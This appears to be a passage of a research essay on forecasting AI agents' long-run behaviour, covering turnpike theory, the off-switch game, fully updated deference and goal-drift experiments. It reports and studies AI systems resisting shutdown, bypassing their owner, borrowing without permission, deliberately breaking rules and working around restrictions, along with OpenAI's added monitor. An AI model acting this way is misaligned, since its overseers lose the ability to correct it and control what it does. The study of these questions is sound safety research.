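Some gains can still carry over from one episode to the next without the agent planning for them. Suppose an agent runs a shop in monthly episodes, and finds each month that winning 5% more customers pays for itself within the month. If the customers stay, the shop has about 80% more of them after a year. The developer can add to the effect by keeping whichever version of the agent has the best results after a year, because this favours versions that happen to leave something useful for later episodes. Cohen and colleagues' sealed room blocks many of these routes, but a shop agent can't be sealed off in this way because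 it has to deal with suppliers and customers.

A short horizon also does little to deter an action that brings reward quickly. In Saklakov's model, even a very impatient agent resists shutdown if it can do so without losing even one step's reward.

The designer can't always solve this by lowering γ further, because useful work takes time too. If the shop agent buys lemonade for $1 a bottle and sells it three days later for $1.50, it earns about 14% a day, and restocking is worthwhile if γ is above about 0.874. Suppose the agent could also borrow against the owner's credit without permission to buy more lemonade. If the extra bottles sell as quickly and at the same price, any γ low enough to make the agent reject the unauthorised purchase would also stop it from restocking the shelves.

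## Using the best steady state as a shortcut

A forecaster who wants to know how an agent will run a shop for the next few years may not have to work out the agent's whole plan. In many problems with a distant end date, an agent following the best plan spends most of its time close to the best steady state, which is the state that best serves its goals among those it could hold indefinitely. Mathematicians call this the turnpike property. It is the strongest result in favour of static models, because finding the best steady state is a static problem.

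### A plan to advertise the shop

Let x be how well known the shop is in its neighbourhood, and u how much the agent advertises. People forget, so x changes each month at the rate

dx/dt = u − x

The agent would like x to be 1, but advertising is expensive. Its cost per month is

(x − 1)² + u²

and it minimises the total over T months, without discounting. At the start nobody knows the shop, so x = 0, and the agent doesn't care what x is after the last day.

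The static version leaves out both the start and the end date. To hold x steady, the agent has to set u equal to x, so it picks the x that minimises (x − 1)² + x². The answer is x = u = 1/2, at a cost of 1/2 per month.

To find the full plan, we compare the cost of a little extra advertising at time t with what it saves later. The extra cost is 2u(t) per unit. Each unit makes the shop better known by one unit, an effect that fades to e^(−(s−t)) by a later time s, when it saves 2(1 − x(s)) per remaining unit. Under the best plan the cost and the saving are equal:

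u(t) = ∫ (1 − x(s)) e^(−(s−t)) ds, from s = t to s = T

If x stays at 1/2 and the end is far away, the right side is also 1/2, so the steady state satisfies the equation. Differentiating the equation gives du/dt = u + x − 1. Combined with the equation for dx/dt, this gives d²y/dt² = 2y for the deviation y = x − 1/2, so y is a combination of e^(−√2 t) and e^(√2 t). The e^(−√2 t) term comes from the starting conditions, and only about 1.4% of it remains after three months. The e^(√2 t) term comes from the end date and is small until the end is near.

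| | 20-month plan | 2-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising on the first day | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Highest x | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Time with x within 0.05 of 1/2 | 17.4 months | None |
| Advertising on the last day | 0 | 0 |
| x on the last day | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Total cost | 10.50 | 1.47 |
| Total cost if u = 1/2 throughout | 10.63 | 1.56 |

In the 20-month plan, x comes within 0.05 of 1/2 after about seven weeks and stays there until the last month. In the 2-month plan it peaks at 0.34 after about 39 days and then falls, so the static answer never describes the shop. Advertising drops to zero at the end of both plans because no time is left for it to save anything.

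### The inequality and its conditions

The state x and the control u can each consist of several numbers. The state changes at the rate f(x, u), and the agent minimises the total of a cost f⁰(x, u) over a period of length T. The static problem is to minimise f⁰(x, u) subject to f(x, u) = 0, and we write its solution as x̄ and ū.

The survey by Trélat and Zuazua (2025), *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, proves the following bound for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, when the problem fixes both the first and the last state:

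‖x(t) − x̄‖ + ‖u(t) − ū‖ + ‖λ(t) − λ̄‖ ≤ C (‖x(0) − x̄‖ + ‖x(T) − x̄‖) (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

The costate, λ, measures how much a small improvement in the state is worth at each moment. In the advertising example, it equals u when suitably scaled. The left side is the total distance of the state, control and costate from their steady values. The right side is large near the start and end of the plan and falls exponentially away from them. The positive constants C and ν don't depend on T, so lengthening the plan lengthens only the middle.

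The theorem has three conditions. The plan must be longer than some minimum. The cost must rise whenever the state or the control moves away from its target, in any direction. And the agent must be able to steer the system from any state to any other, which control theorists call controllability.

Most real problems aren't linear. Trélat and Zuazua (2014) proved a version for nonlinear problems in *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control*. The survey's improved form requires that the control at the steady state is not at the limit of what the agent can do, that the costs curve upwards at the steady state even after allowing for curvature in the dynamics, and that the agent can steer the linear approximation of the system. With a mild condition on how the problem specifies the two ends, the same kind of exponential bound then holds for the best plan among those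 that stay near the steady state, though a plan that goes elsewhere may be better. The survey's form drops the 2014 theorem's requirement that the end conditions on the costate be close to its steady value.

A simpler argument explains why long plans settle. In the advertising example, a little algebra gives

cost per month = 1/2 + dx/dt + (x − 1/2)² + (u − 1/2)²

The total cost is therefore T/2, plus the change in x, plus the accumulated squared deviations from the steady state. Advertising at 1/2 throughout never costs more than T/2 + 0.625, so the best plan doesn't either. Since x starts at 0 and can't end below 0, the squared deviations under the best plan add up to at most 0.625, however long the plan is. This argument limits the total time the agent spends away from the steady state, but it doesn't establish the exponential rate. Trélat and Zuazua discuss its general form, which relies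 on a property called dissipativity.

### From economic growth to forecasting

The name comes from the economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors, who were studying how an economy should build up its capital. They compared the best long-run path to an American toll highway, or turnpike. A driver making a short trip may do better on minor roads, but if the start and the destination are far enough apart, "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike". Their turnpike was steady growth, in which the mix of capital goods stays the same while the amounts increase. Over a long enough period, an economy should keep to the fastest-growing mix most of the time, even if its planners want a different mix at the end. Trélat and Zuazua write that John von Neumann and Frank Ramsey had already observed the phenomenon.

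The static answer describes the middle of a long plan, but not its start or end. How long the plan must be depends on ν. In the advertising example, x gets within 0.05 of 1/2 only if the plan lasts at least about 3.6 months. If ν were ten times smaller, the plan would have to be about ten times as long.

The start and the end can be forecast separately. To forecast the agent's advertising on the first day, a forecaster needs to know x, but hardly needs to know whether the plan lasts 20 months or 200. For the last month, what the owner wants on the last day matters more. If the owner plans to sell the shop and insists on x = 1, the agent follows almost the same 20-month plan until near the end, then raises its advertising to about 1.71 instead of cutting it to zero. A forecaster who had watched only the middle of the plan couldn't tell which ending to expect.

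An agent with a moving horizon never reaches the end of its plan. If it always looks two months ahead, the shop settles at x ≈ 0.476, even though no single plan settles. With a horizon of one month, the shop settles at about 0.40. The static answer can therefore be a good forecast even for an agent with a fairly short planning horizon, as long as it keeps replanning.

Sometimes only part of the state settles. Trélat and Zuazua describe a model of a runner in a 1,500-metre race, whose speed stays almost constant except at the start and the finish, although the runner's position keeps changing. A shop's stock and advertising may settle in the same way while its bank balance keeps growing. A forecaster can then use a static model for the stock but not for the balance.

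### Several steady states, or none within reach

A problem can have more than one steady state that is better than its neighbours. Trélat and Zuazua give an example in which the state changes at the rate 4x + αx³ + u, with the same cost function as in the advertising example. They set α to about −1.0226, which makes two steady states equally good, one at x ≈ 0.059 and one at x ≈ 1.961. They computed the best plans of length 2 that end at x = 1. The plan settles near the lower state if it starts below a threshold between 1.16 and 1.17, and near the higher state if it starts above that threshold. A forecaster can't tell from the static problem alone which state to expect, and near the threshold even a small error in measuring the starting point can lead to the wrong answer.

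The same system has a much worse steady state at x ≈ −1.925, with a cost of about 8.7 per unit of time instead of 0.94. When the agent starts at −2 and may end anywhere, the best plan stays near the bad state if the plan lasts less than about 2.3 units of time, because leaving would cost more than it saves. If the plan is slightly longer, it moves to the state at 0.059. A little more time can therefore change such an agent's behaviour completely, even though its goals and options are the same.

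The best steady state may also be unreachable. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (Caillau, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) discusses a boat that has to reach an island in a canal. If the current is stronger than the boat's top speed, the boat can't hold its position, and it can't return once it has drifted past the island. A shop that has permanently lost its licence faces a similar problem. The static problem still has an answer, but the agent can't reach it from where it is.

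### When moving is better than staying

In some problems, a cycle is better than every steady state. If each delivery of lemonade costs $10, storage costs 5 cents per bottle per day and customers buy 20 bottles a day, an agent that orders 20 bottles every day pays about $10.50 a day. If it orders 100 bottles every five days, it holds 50 bottles on average and pays about $4.50 a day. Its stock keeps rising and falling, so no single level describes it.

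Trélat and Zuazua construct a case in which the static problem has exactly one solution and still gives the wrong forecast. A point in a plane circles the origin if the agent does nothing. The best place to hold it still is half a unit from the origin, where the penalty is 1/2 per unit of time. But on a circle of radius 3 the penalty is zero, and the point stays on that circle without effort. Over 100 time units, the total penalty is about 52.4 for a plan that settles at the steady state and about 45.7 for one that moves out to the circle, goes round it and comes back. In other examples, the system under the best long plan spends most of its time in a region where it moves chaotically.

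When the best plan settles into a regular cycle, the turnpike idea still applies, with the cycle in place of the steady state. The forecaster then has to find the best cycle, which is a dynamic problem, but a much shorter one than planning the whole period.

An agent whose resources keep growing may have no steady state. In the earlier example with logarithmic rewards and γ = 0.99, the stock grows by about 2% per step forever, but the agent always uses the same fraction of it, 1 − γ, or 1% per step. The forecaster can find this steady ratio instead, as in Samuelson's growth problem.

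### Impatient agents

All the theorems from the survey discussed so far concern agents that don't discount. Discounting first of all moves the state at which the plan settles. If the agent in the advertising example discounts at a rate ρ per month, future savings shrink faster, and it settles at

x = 1/(2 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.01, or γ ≈ 0.99 per month, this value is 0.4975, so the undiscounted static answer is still nearly right. With ρ = 1, or γ ≈ 0.37, the value falls to 1/3. A modeller can correct for discounting by including ρ when solving for the steady state.

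In other problems an impatient agent never settles. Boldrin and Montrucchio, in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that when the discount factor is small enough, the rule that takes the economy from today's capital to tomorrow's can have any shape. They start with any twice-differentiable rule and construct a growth problem for which following it is optimal. One such rule is

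x(t + 1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t))

which is a standard example of chaos. If x starts at 0.300, it is about 0.45 after eight steps. If it starts at 0.301, it is about 0.72. An agent that optimises perfectly, in an environment with fixed rules and no randomness, can therefore be almost impossible to forecast more than a few steps ahead.

Boldrin and Montrucchio's theorem means that a forecaster who knows only that an agent is impatient and acts optimally can't conclude that its behaviour will settle down. The theorem doesn't show that chaos is common, because they choose the rewards to fit the rule.

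Three-step cycles require a particularly low discount factor. In the standard class of growth models, such a cycle can be optimal only if the discount factor, γ, is below (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model* (Deng, Khan and Mitra, 2020) reports that Mitra found this exact limit in 1996, as did Nishimura and Yano independently. *On the Least Upper Bound of Discount Factors That Are Compatible* (2012) cites earlier examples with γ around 0.36 and a proof by Sorger that γ can't exceed 0.5478 in such a cycle. Three-step cycles matter because if a continuous rule for a single variable has one, it also has cycles of every other length and paths that never settle into any cycle.

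A γ of 0.382 gives a planning horizon of only about 1.6 steps, which seems very short if a step is a day. But if the agent can change its stock only once every 30 days, the same γ is equivalent to about 0.968 per day. The limit also applies only to three-step cycles, since some four-step cycles can be optimal for any γ below 1.

### Steady distributions and learned world models

Even when a system never settles, the proportion of time it spends in each state may be steady. Suppose an agent promptly repairs the drinks fridge, which has a 20% chance of failing each day. The fridge keeps switching between working and broken. But if 5/6 of a large number of such fridges work this morning, then 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 = 5/6 of them will work tomorrow. A forecaster can therefore use 5/6 as the chance that the fridge works on a distant day, without simulating the days in between. A fridge that works today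 has an 80% chance of working tomorrow and an 84% chance the day after, which is already close to 5/6.

Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, apply this idea to learned world models, which are neural networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. To look far ahead, a world model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors can build up until the predictions become useless. Du and Chen designed a model whose internal state always has the same steady distribution, a standard bell curve in many dimensions, whatever the network has learned. To see what the model will predict in the distant future, they draw random points from that distribution and convert them into images, without running the model step by step.

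Du and Chen trained this model and five others on twelve simulated control tasks, three times each, and ran them for 100,000 steps. All 294,912 simulated runs of their model stayed within numerical limits. For four of the alternatives, between about half and three quarters of the runs exceeded those limits. The fifth, a variant of their own design, had 21 runs that did. They also used the static samples to predict how far the model's images would differ from the real data after 100,000 steps. Averaged over the tasks, the prediction was off by 0.0002, while the difference itself ranged from about 0.003 to 0.076.

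The model was worse at short-term prediction. Its mean squared error ten steps ahead was 0.127, compared with 0.071 for an alternative that lost almost half its runs. On four of the tasks, Du and Chen also tested DreamerV3, an established world model with more parameters. Its ten-step error was 0.002, compared with 0.121 for their model. DreamerV3 kept all its runs for 1,000 steps, but Du and Chen did not measure its long-run distribution.

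Du and Chen's model was also unreliable for planning, even though its long-run distribution was reliable. In 19 of 36 planning tests, the planner failed because too few of its simulated futures were usable. Their method also assumes that the agent keeps acting as it did when they collected the data. They can bound the effect of a policy change, but the bound gets weaker as the new policy moves away from the old one. A planner that always picks a single best action differs too much from the randomised policy in the data for the bound to apply.

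## Adding learning and change within the agent

Du and Chen can bound the effect of a small change in an agent's policy, but a learning agent may end up behaving very differently from how it began, even if nothing around it changes. A modeller can still describe such an agent with a stationary model by including the agent's changing beliefs in the state, as with the date or the agent's chance of success.

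### Beliefs as part of the state

A belief state lists the probabilities that the agent gives to things it can't observe. After each observation, the agent revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the observation, so the modeller can drop the rest of the agent's history. The Bellman equation becomes

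V(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

Here b is the agent's belief (together with anything it can see, such as the stock), R(b, a) is the reward it expects, o is what it may observe next, and b′ is the belief it would then hold. Neither the equation nor the best policy depends on the date, so the agent acts differently over time only because b changes.

Suppose the shop agent has one slot to fill in the drinks fridge. A familiar drink earns $0.60 a day. An untried drink has a 10% chance of earning $1 a day forever and otherwise earns nothing, and a single day's trial reveals which. If the agent never tries it, the slot is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). If it tries the new drink today and then keeps the better of the two, the slot is worth

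0.1 × 1/(1 − γ) + 0.9 × γ × 0.6/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, trying the new drink is worth $5.86 and staying with the familiar one is worth $6, so the agent never tries the new drink. At γ = 0.99, the values are $63.46 and $60, so the agent tries it on the first day. The two values are equal at γ ≈ 0.926, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about 13.5 days.

A model without beliefs would replace the uncertain drink with its average, $0.10 a day, and predict that no agent ever stocks it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this replacement is correct for an agent that can't learn anything more about its rewards. It fails here because the agent learns from one day's sales which drink to sell on every later day.

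### When learning can be left out

Learning that ends quickly can still have lasting effects. The trial of the new drink takes one day, but it can permanently change what the shop sells. Among many shops run by agents with γ = 0.99, nine in ten return to the familiar drink on the second day. A forecast that ignores learning is wrong about those shops only on the first day, but it is wrong about the rest every day. After the first day, the slot earns an average of $0.64 across all the shops, so the forecast is about 6% too low for the whole group.

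At γ = 0.9 the agent never starts to learn, so its belief stays at 10%. An observer who sees it sell the familiar drink for a year can't conclude that the new one is bad, or that the agent knows it is bad.

Learning changes an agent's behaviour much less when the agent can learn from whatever it does. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) includes an example in which one action succeeds two times in three and another one time in three. Suppose the actions are ordering from two suppliers, A and B, who deliver on time at those rates, and the agent knows the rates but not which supplier is which. Each delivery then doubles or halves the odds that A is the better supplier. The agent's belief state is a single number n, the count of deliveries that favoured A minus the count that favoured B, and the odds are 2ⁿ to 1.

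Starting from even odds, the agent needs about 21 deliveries on average to become 99% sure which supplier is better. If it always orders from whichever looks better, it places about 4.5 orders in total with the worse one, which causes about 1.5 extra late deliveries. With one order a day, a forecaster who assumed the agent knew the better supplier from the start would predict about 243 on-time deliveries in a year, an error of less than 1%.

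The same forecaster still couldn't predict which supplier the agent would choose without knowing which one is better. The approximation also depends on the suppliers' reliability staying the same. If it changed every few weeks, perhaps because the suppliers were learning how to treat the shop, the agent would often have to start again just as it became confident.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

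Trying the new drink costs the agent at most one day's earnings. Suppose instead that a bad drink would make customers ill and close the shop for good. Trying it is then worth 0.1/(1 − γ), which is less than 0.6/(1 − γ) for every γ, so even a very patient agent does not try it. The forecast without learning is right again, but only because the risk of closure gives the agent good reason not to find out whether the drink is good.

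Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes such cases by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. In every environment that follows computable rules, the value of such an agent's behaviour approaches the best value available from its current position. To guarantee this, the agent has to keep testing every course of action from time to time, because one it has neglected might have become better.

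Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the environment offers no way to collect almost the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens to such an agent or eventually goes out of its reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to, which they call being incapacitated. The optimality guarantee still holds because it only concerns the best value achievable from the current position, so an agent in a trap where no action helps is acting optimally.

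A forecast that a learning agent will "end up acting optimally" can therefore be correct and still give almost no information about what happens to the agent. But the theorem doesn't cover every capable learner. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward may stop exploring early, as the agent with γ = 0.9 does, and so may never encounter the danger.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to gain more information. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Its designers want this decline when the agent defers only to learn, but it would be less welcome if the mentor were also there to stop the agent.

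### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a one-shot game to study when an agent would let someone switch it off. Put in terms of the shop, the agent wants to run a promotion that is worth U to the owner. The agent's only aim is to do what is good for the owner, but it is uncertain about U. It has three options:

- It can run the promotion at once and bypass the owner, which is worth U.
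- It can propose the promotion and wait. The owner, who knows U, either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches the agent off, for a value of 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational owner lets the promotion go ahead only if U is at least 0. Waiting therefore gives the agent U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is never worse than either alternative. If the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The agent has a reason to keep its off switch because it can learn about U from the owner's decision.

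*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the agent's belief state in this game as a probability distribution over U. Let it be a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where μ is positive. Without the owner, the agent would run the promotion, so the gain from waiting is the average loss that the owner prevents:

σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With μ = 0.5, the gain is about 0.198 when σ = 1 and about 0.002 when σ = 0.25. If asking also brings a loss of 0.01, perhaps because the owner takes time to reply, the agent asks in the first case and bypasses the owner in the second.

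Learning can take an agent from one case to the other. Suppose the agent can also study the owner's past decisions. Each decision gives a noisy reading of U with a standard deviation of 1, and the readings average 0.5.

| Readings so far | Standard deviation of belief | Chance that the promotion is harmful | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 31% | 0.198 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 7% | 0.0098 |
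| 15 | 0.25 | 2% | 0.002 |

If asking reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01, the agent still asks after seven readings but not after eight. A forecaster who solved the game only at the start would predict the first decision correctly but get most of the later decisions wrong. Asking once can also be enough, because after a perfectly rational owner approves a promotion, the agent knows that U isn't negative and gains nothing by asking about that promotion again.

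If the agent's beliefs are accurate, the owner loses very little when the agent stops asking. The danger is an agent that is more certain than its evidence warrants. If the right standard deviation is 1 and the agent believes it is 0.25, it saves 0.01 by not asking but gives up a benefit of 0.198. Making every agent extremely uncertain would reduce this danger, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that is more uncertain than it should be produces less value. The loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from.

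Whether the agent defers also depends on how good the owner's judgement is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect owner who allows the promotion with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and no penalty for asking, waiting gains the agent about 0.105 if β is 0.5. If β is 2, waiting loses it about 0.104, so the agent goes ahead without asking. An owner with β = 2 would approve a promotion worth −1 about 38% of the time. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

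Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave a version of the game with repeated decisions to later work. They acknowledge that their result depends on the owner being the only source of information about U. With other sources, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this possibility into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. The objection concerns assistance games, the broader class of models in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes replies by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

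In the essay's example, a machine thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and starts making blue paperclips. People rush to switch it off, so it concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and that the other two options are equally likely. Whether it picks one or makes half of each, it expects to achieve half of the possible value. It should therefore let itself be switched off if people, left to themselves, would achieve more than half by its own measure. With a million possibilities instead of two, people would have to achieve only a tiny fraction of the value, so the case for deferring looks overwhelming.

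But the machine can also resist, keep studying people until it knows which possibility is right, and then achieve the full value. By its own measure, that is better than being switched off. If it expects to succeed, it has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain.

Whether the resistance is harmful depends on what the machine eventually learns. Let U be an action's actual value to people, and let W be the machine's estimate of that value after it has all the evidence it can get. If W always equals U, the machine needs no off switch, because it will stop whenever stopping is best. If its designers got the learning rule wrong, W will be positive for some actions where U is negative. People need the switch for exactly those actions, but the machine won't defer to them when they try to use it.

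Russell replied that the machine becomes certain of something false only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero at the start. Otherwise it keeps acting cautiously, observing and asking permission. He saw no problem with the machine merely continuing to observe if that is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it isn't, the machine has a reason to ask. He added that people could still do very well with a machine whose final view was slightly wrong. If maximising W gives them 99.9% of the value that maximising U would, that is probably far better than they could manage unaided.

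Yudkowsky answered that a machine will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than what it gives up to get it, and that it can predict when it will reach that point. He also expects any learning rule people can currently write down to lead to values far from human ones. He thinks the machine wouldn't let people correct it unless the rule were perfect, in which case it would be safe without an off switch.

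The essay concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Neither side's argument implies that uncertainty will keep a machine deferring to people indefinitely. On Russell's account, too, a machine that already knows what a person will decide is indifferent between asking and acting. A forecaster who relies on the one-shot result should therefore find out how fast the agent is learning and what it loses by asking.

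### Later versions of the game

Deference can fail even without learning if the agent knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. New code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0.

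If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore includes running some code without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. They assume that asking the user does not reduce the payoff. According to them, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original game depend on this assumption.

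*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people make mistakes, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty isn't always enough. The paper leaves the repeated game for future work.

Other recent proposals try to make an agent's deference independent of its uncertainty, which would also keep learning from weakening it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate utilities, including a penalty on moves that permanently remove later options. The safety utilities take strict priority over the agent's task, and the paper extends its result from one step to many. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses when people should step in, given that they can't check everything, and sets aside the question of what they want.

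Researchers also disagree about how a well-behaved agent should treat its own shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says the agent should neither block its shutdown nor bring it about. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires this only in specified circumstances and allows the agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

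*The Veto Variable* (2026) collects the ways the original argument can fail. The agent may be overconfident, the person's decisions may be a poor guide to what she wants, or the agent may be able to learn this from another source. The paper also cites Ryan Carey's argument that an agent with a wrong initial view of human values or rationality can resist correction even inside a framework designed to prevent such resistance. In contrast, it cites Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises resistance could plausibly make deference stable. Such deference would come from habit rather than doubt, so an agent wouldn't lose it merely by becoming better informed.

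### Does a learning agent have a fixed policy?

The AI researcher Alex Flint has criticised the usual model of an agent because it lets the environment change but keeps the agent's policy fixed. One method he criticises is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's values by looking for one set that explains all their observed behaviour. A machine that applied this method to a child would assume that the child's present values will last into adulthood.

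Flint also thinks the assumption misleads designers. If they picture a future AI system as a fixed decision rule, they will believe they must solve every problem before switching it on, and may overlook designs that people could keep changing afterwards. One could let the agent's actions alter its own policy, but he objects that if every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems of planning and reinforcement learning no longer hold.

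Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by defining a policy as a function of the agent's whole history, so a policy can prescribe one kind of behaviour for the first 100 steps and another later. An agent can therefore learn for years without its policy changing. For example, the agent that tries the new drink follows a single rule throughout, which is to stock it for one day and then keep whichever drink earns more.

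The reply doesn't cover retraining. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has sold the familiar drink for 200 days when its developer retrains it to act as if γ were 0.99. On day 201 it tries the new drink. Under the old policy, the agent would have kept selling the familiar drink after the same 200 days, so the cause of the change isn't in the history. A modeller can always write a larger function that follows the old policy until day 200 and the new one afterwards, but to write it in advance, the modeller has to know what the developer will do.

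If the forecaster knows something about the developer, the model can include it. For example, if there is a 1% chance each day that the developer installs the more patient version, there is a 63% chance that the shop will try the new drink within 100 days, although the present agent never would. Including the agent's version in the state makes the model stationary again, but its accuracy is limited by how well the forecaster can guess what the next version will be.

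A static model can account for some self-modification. If an agent can foresee what a change to its own program will do, its original policy already determines whether it makes the change, and a forecaster can reason from the agent's present goals. After the change, the new program determines what the agent does, so if the agent made a mistake in rewriting itself or accidentally altered its goals, a forecaster can no longer predict its behavior from its original goals.

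### Do short tests predict long runs?

A language model's behaviour can change as its record of a task grows, even if its weights stay fixed. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in four language models that managed a simulated investment fund. Each model had instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 quarters, it received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal but never ordered it to switch.

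The drift score compares this run with an undisturbed one. If a model puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal.

Another test was harder because the model had to switch goals. Its lasting goal was low emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund met a set target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. In general, the models drifted more by keeping unsuitable shares than by buying new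 unsuitable ones.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone didn't explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of these replies. They call the evidence that the models were copying their own past behaviour suggestive, and most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

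If copying is the cause, a short test may predict a long run quite well as long as the right behaviour stays the same, because the agent starts correctly and repeats itself. The test is much less useful for predicting what happens when the agent has to do something different.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models showed no drift over 30 quarters under pressure. The researchers then let each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters while drifting from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

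They also reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 quarters and left the rest of the record unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. All this fits a fixed policy over histories, since each model's weights stayed the same. But a forecaster would have predicted the wrong purchases if their model of the state included only the current instructions and the market, and not what the agent or its predecessor had already done.

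Drift can also build up within a few steps. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in random order and a rule to follow throughout. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. In one experiment, the rule was to favour speed over an extra security check. GPT-5 mini deliberately broke it in none of the ten runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth request, according to another language model that judged its intentions.

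A check on the first request would have shown full compliance. The same check would have been a fairly good guide to the other two agents' behaviour, since Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke this rule and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run, starting at the first request. The agents were also much less likely to break a rule that favoured security than one that opposed it. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the rule agrees or conflicts with the agent's trained values, as well as how long the task is. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

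Business simulations also compare short and long tasks. The sub-tasks in *Vending-Bench* are deliberately easy, so when performance declines over long runs, as it often does, this suggests that agents lose coherence rather than lack skill. Testing each sub-task separately would have overestimated performance on the full task. A forecaster can't tell from the final bank balance why performance declined. According to *AutoVend*'s review of earlier work, some evaluations therefore also trace gains and losses to particular actions, and others test whether agents turn experience into reusable skills.

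OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives similar evidence from limited internal use of a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, and a series of steps that each looked harmless could add up to something unacceptable. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs.

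OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The replay tested situations OpenAI already knew about, so it supports the claim that those failures are now rarer more strongly than the claim that an even longer run won't produce new ones.

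## Adding delay

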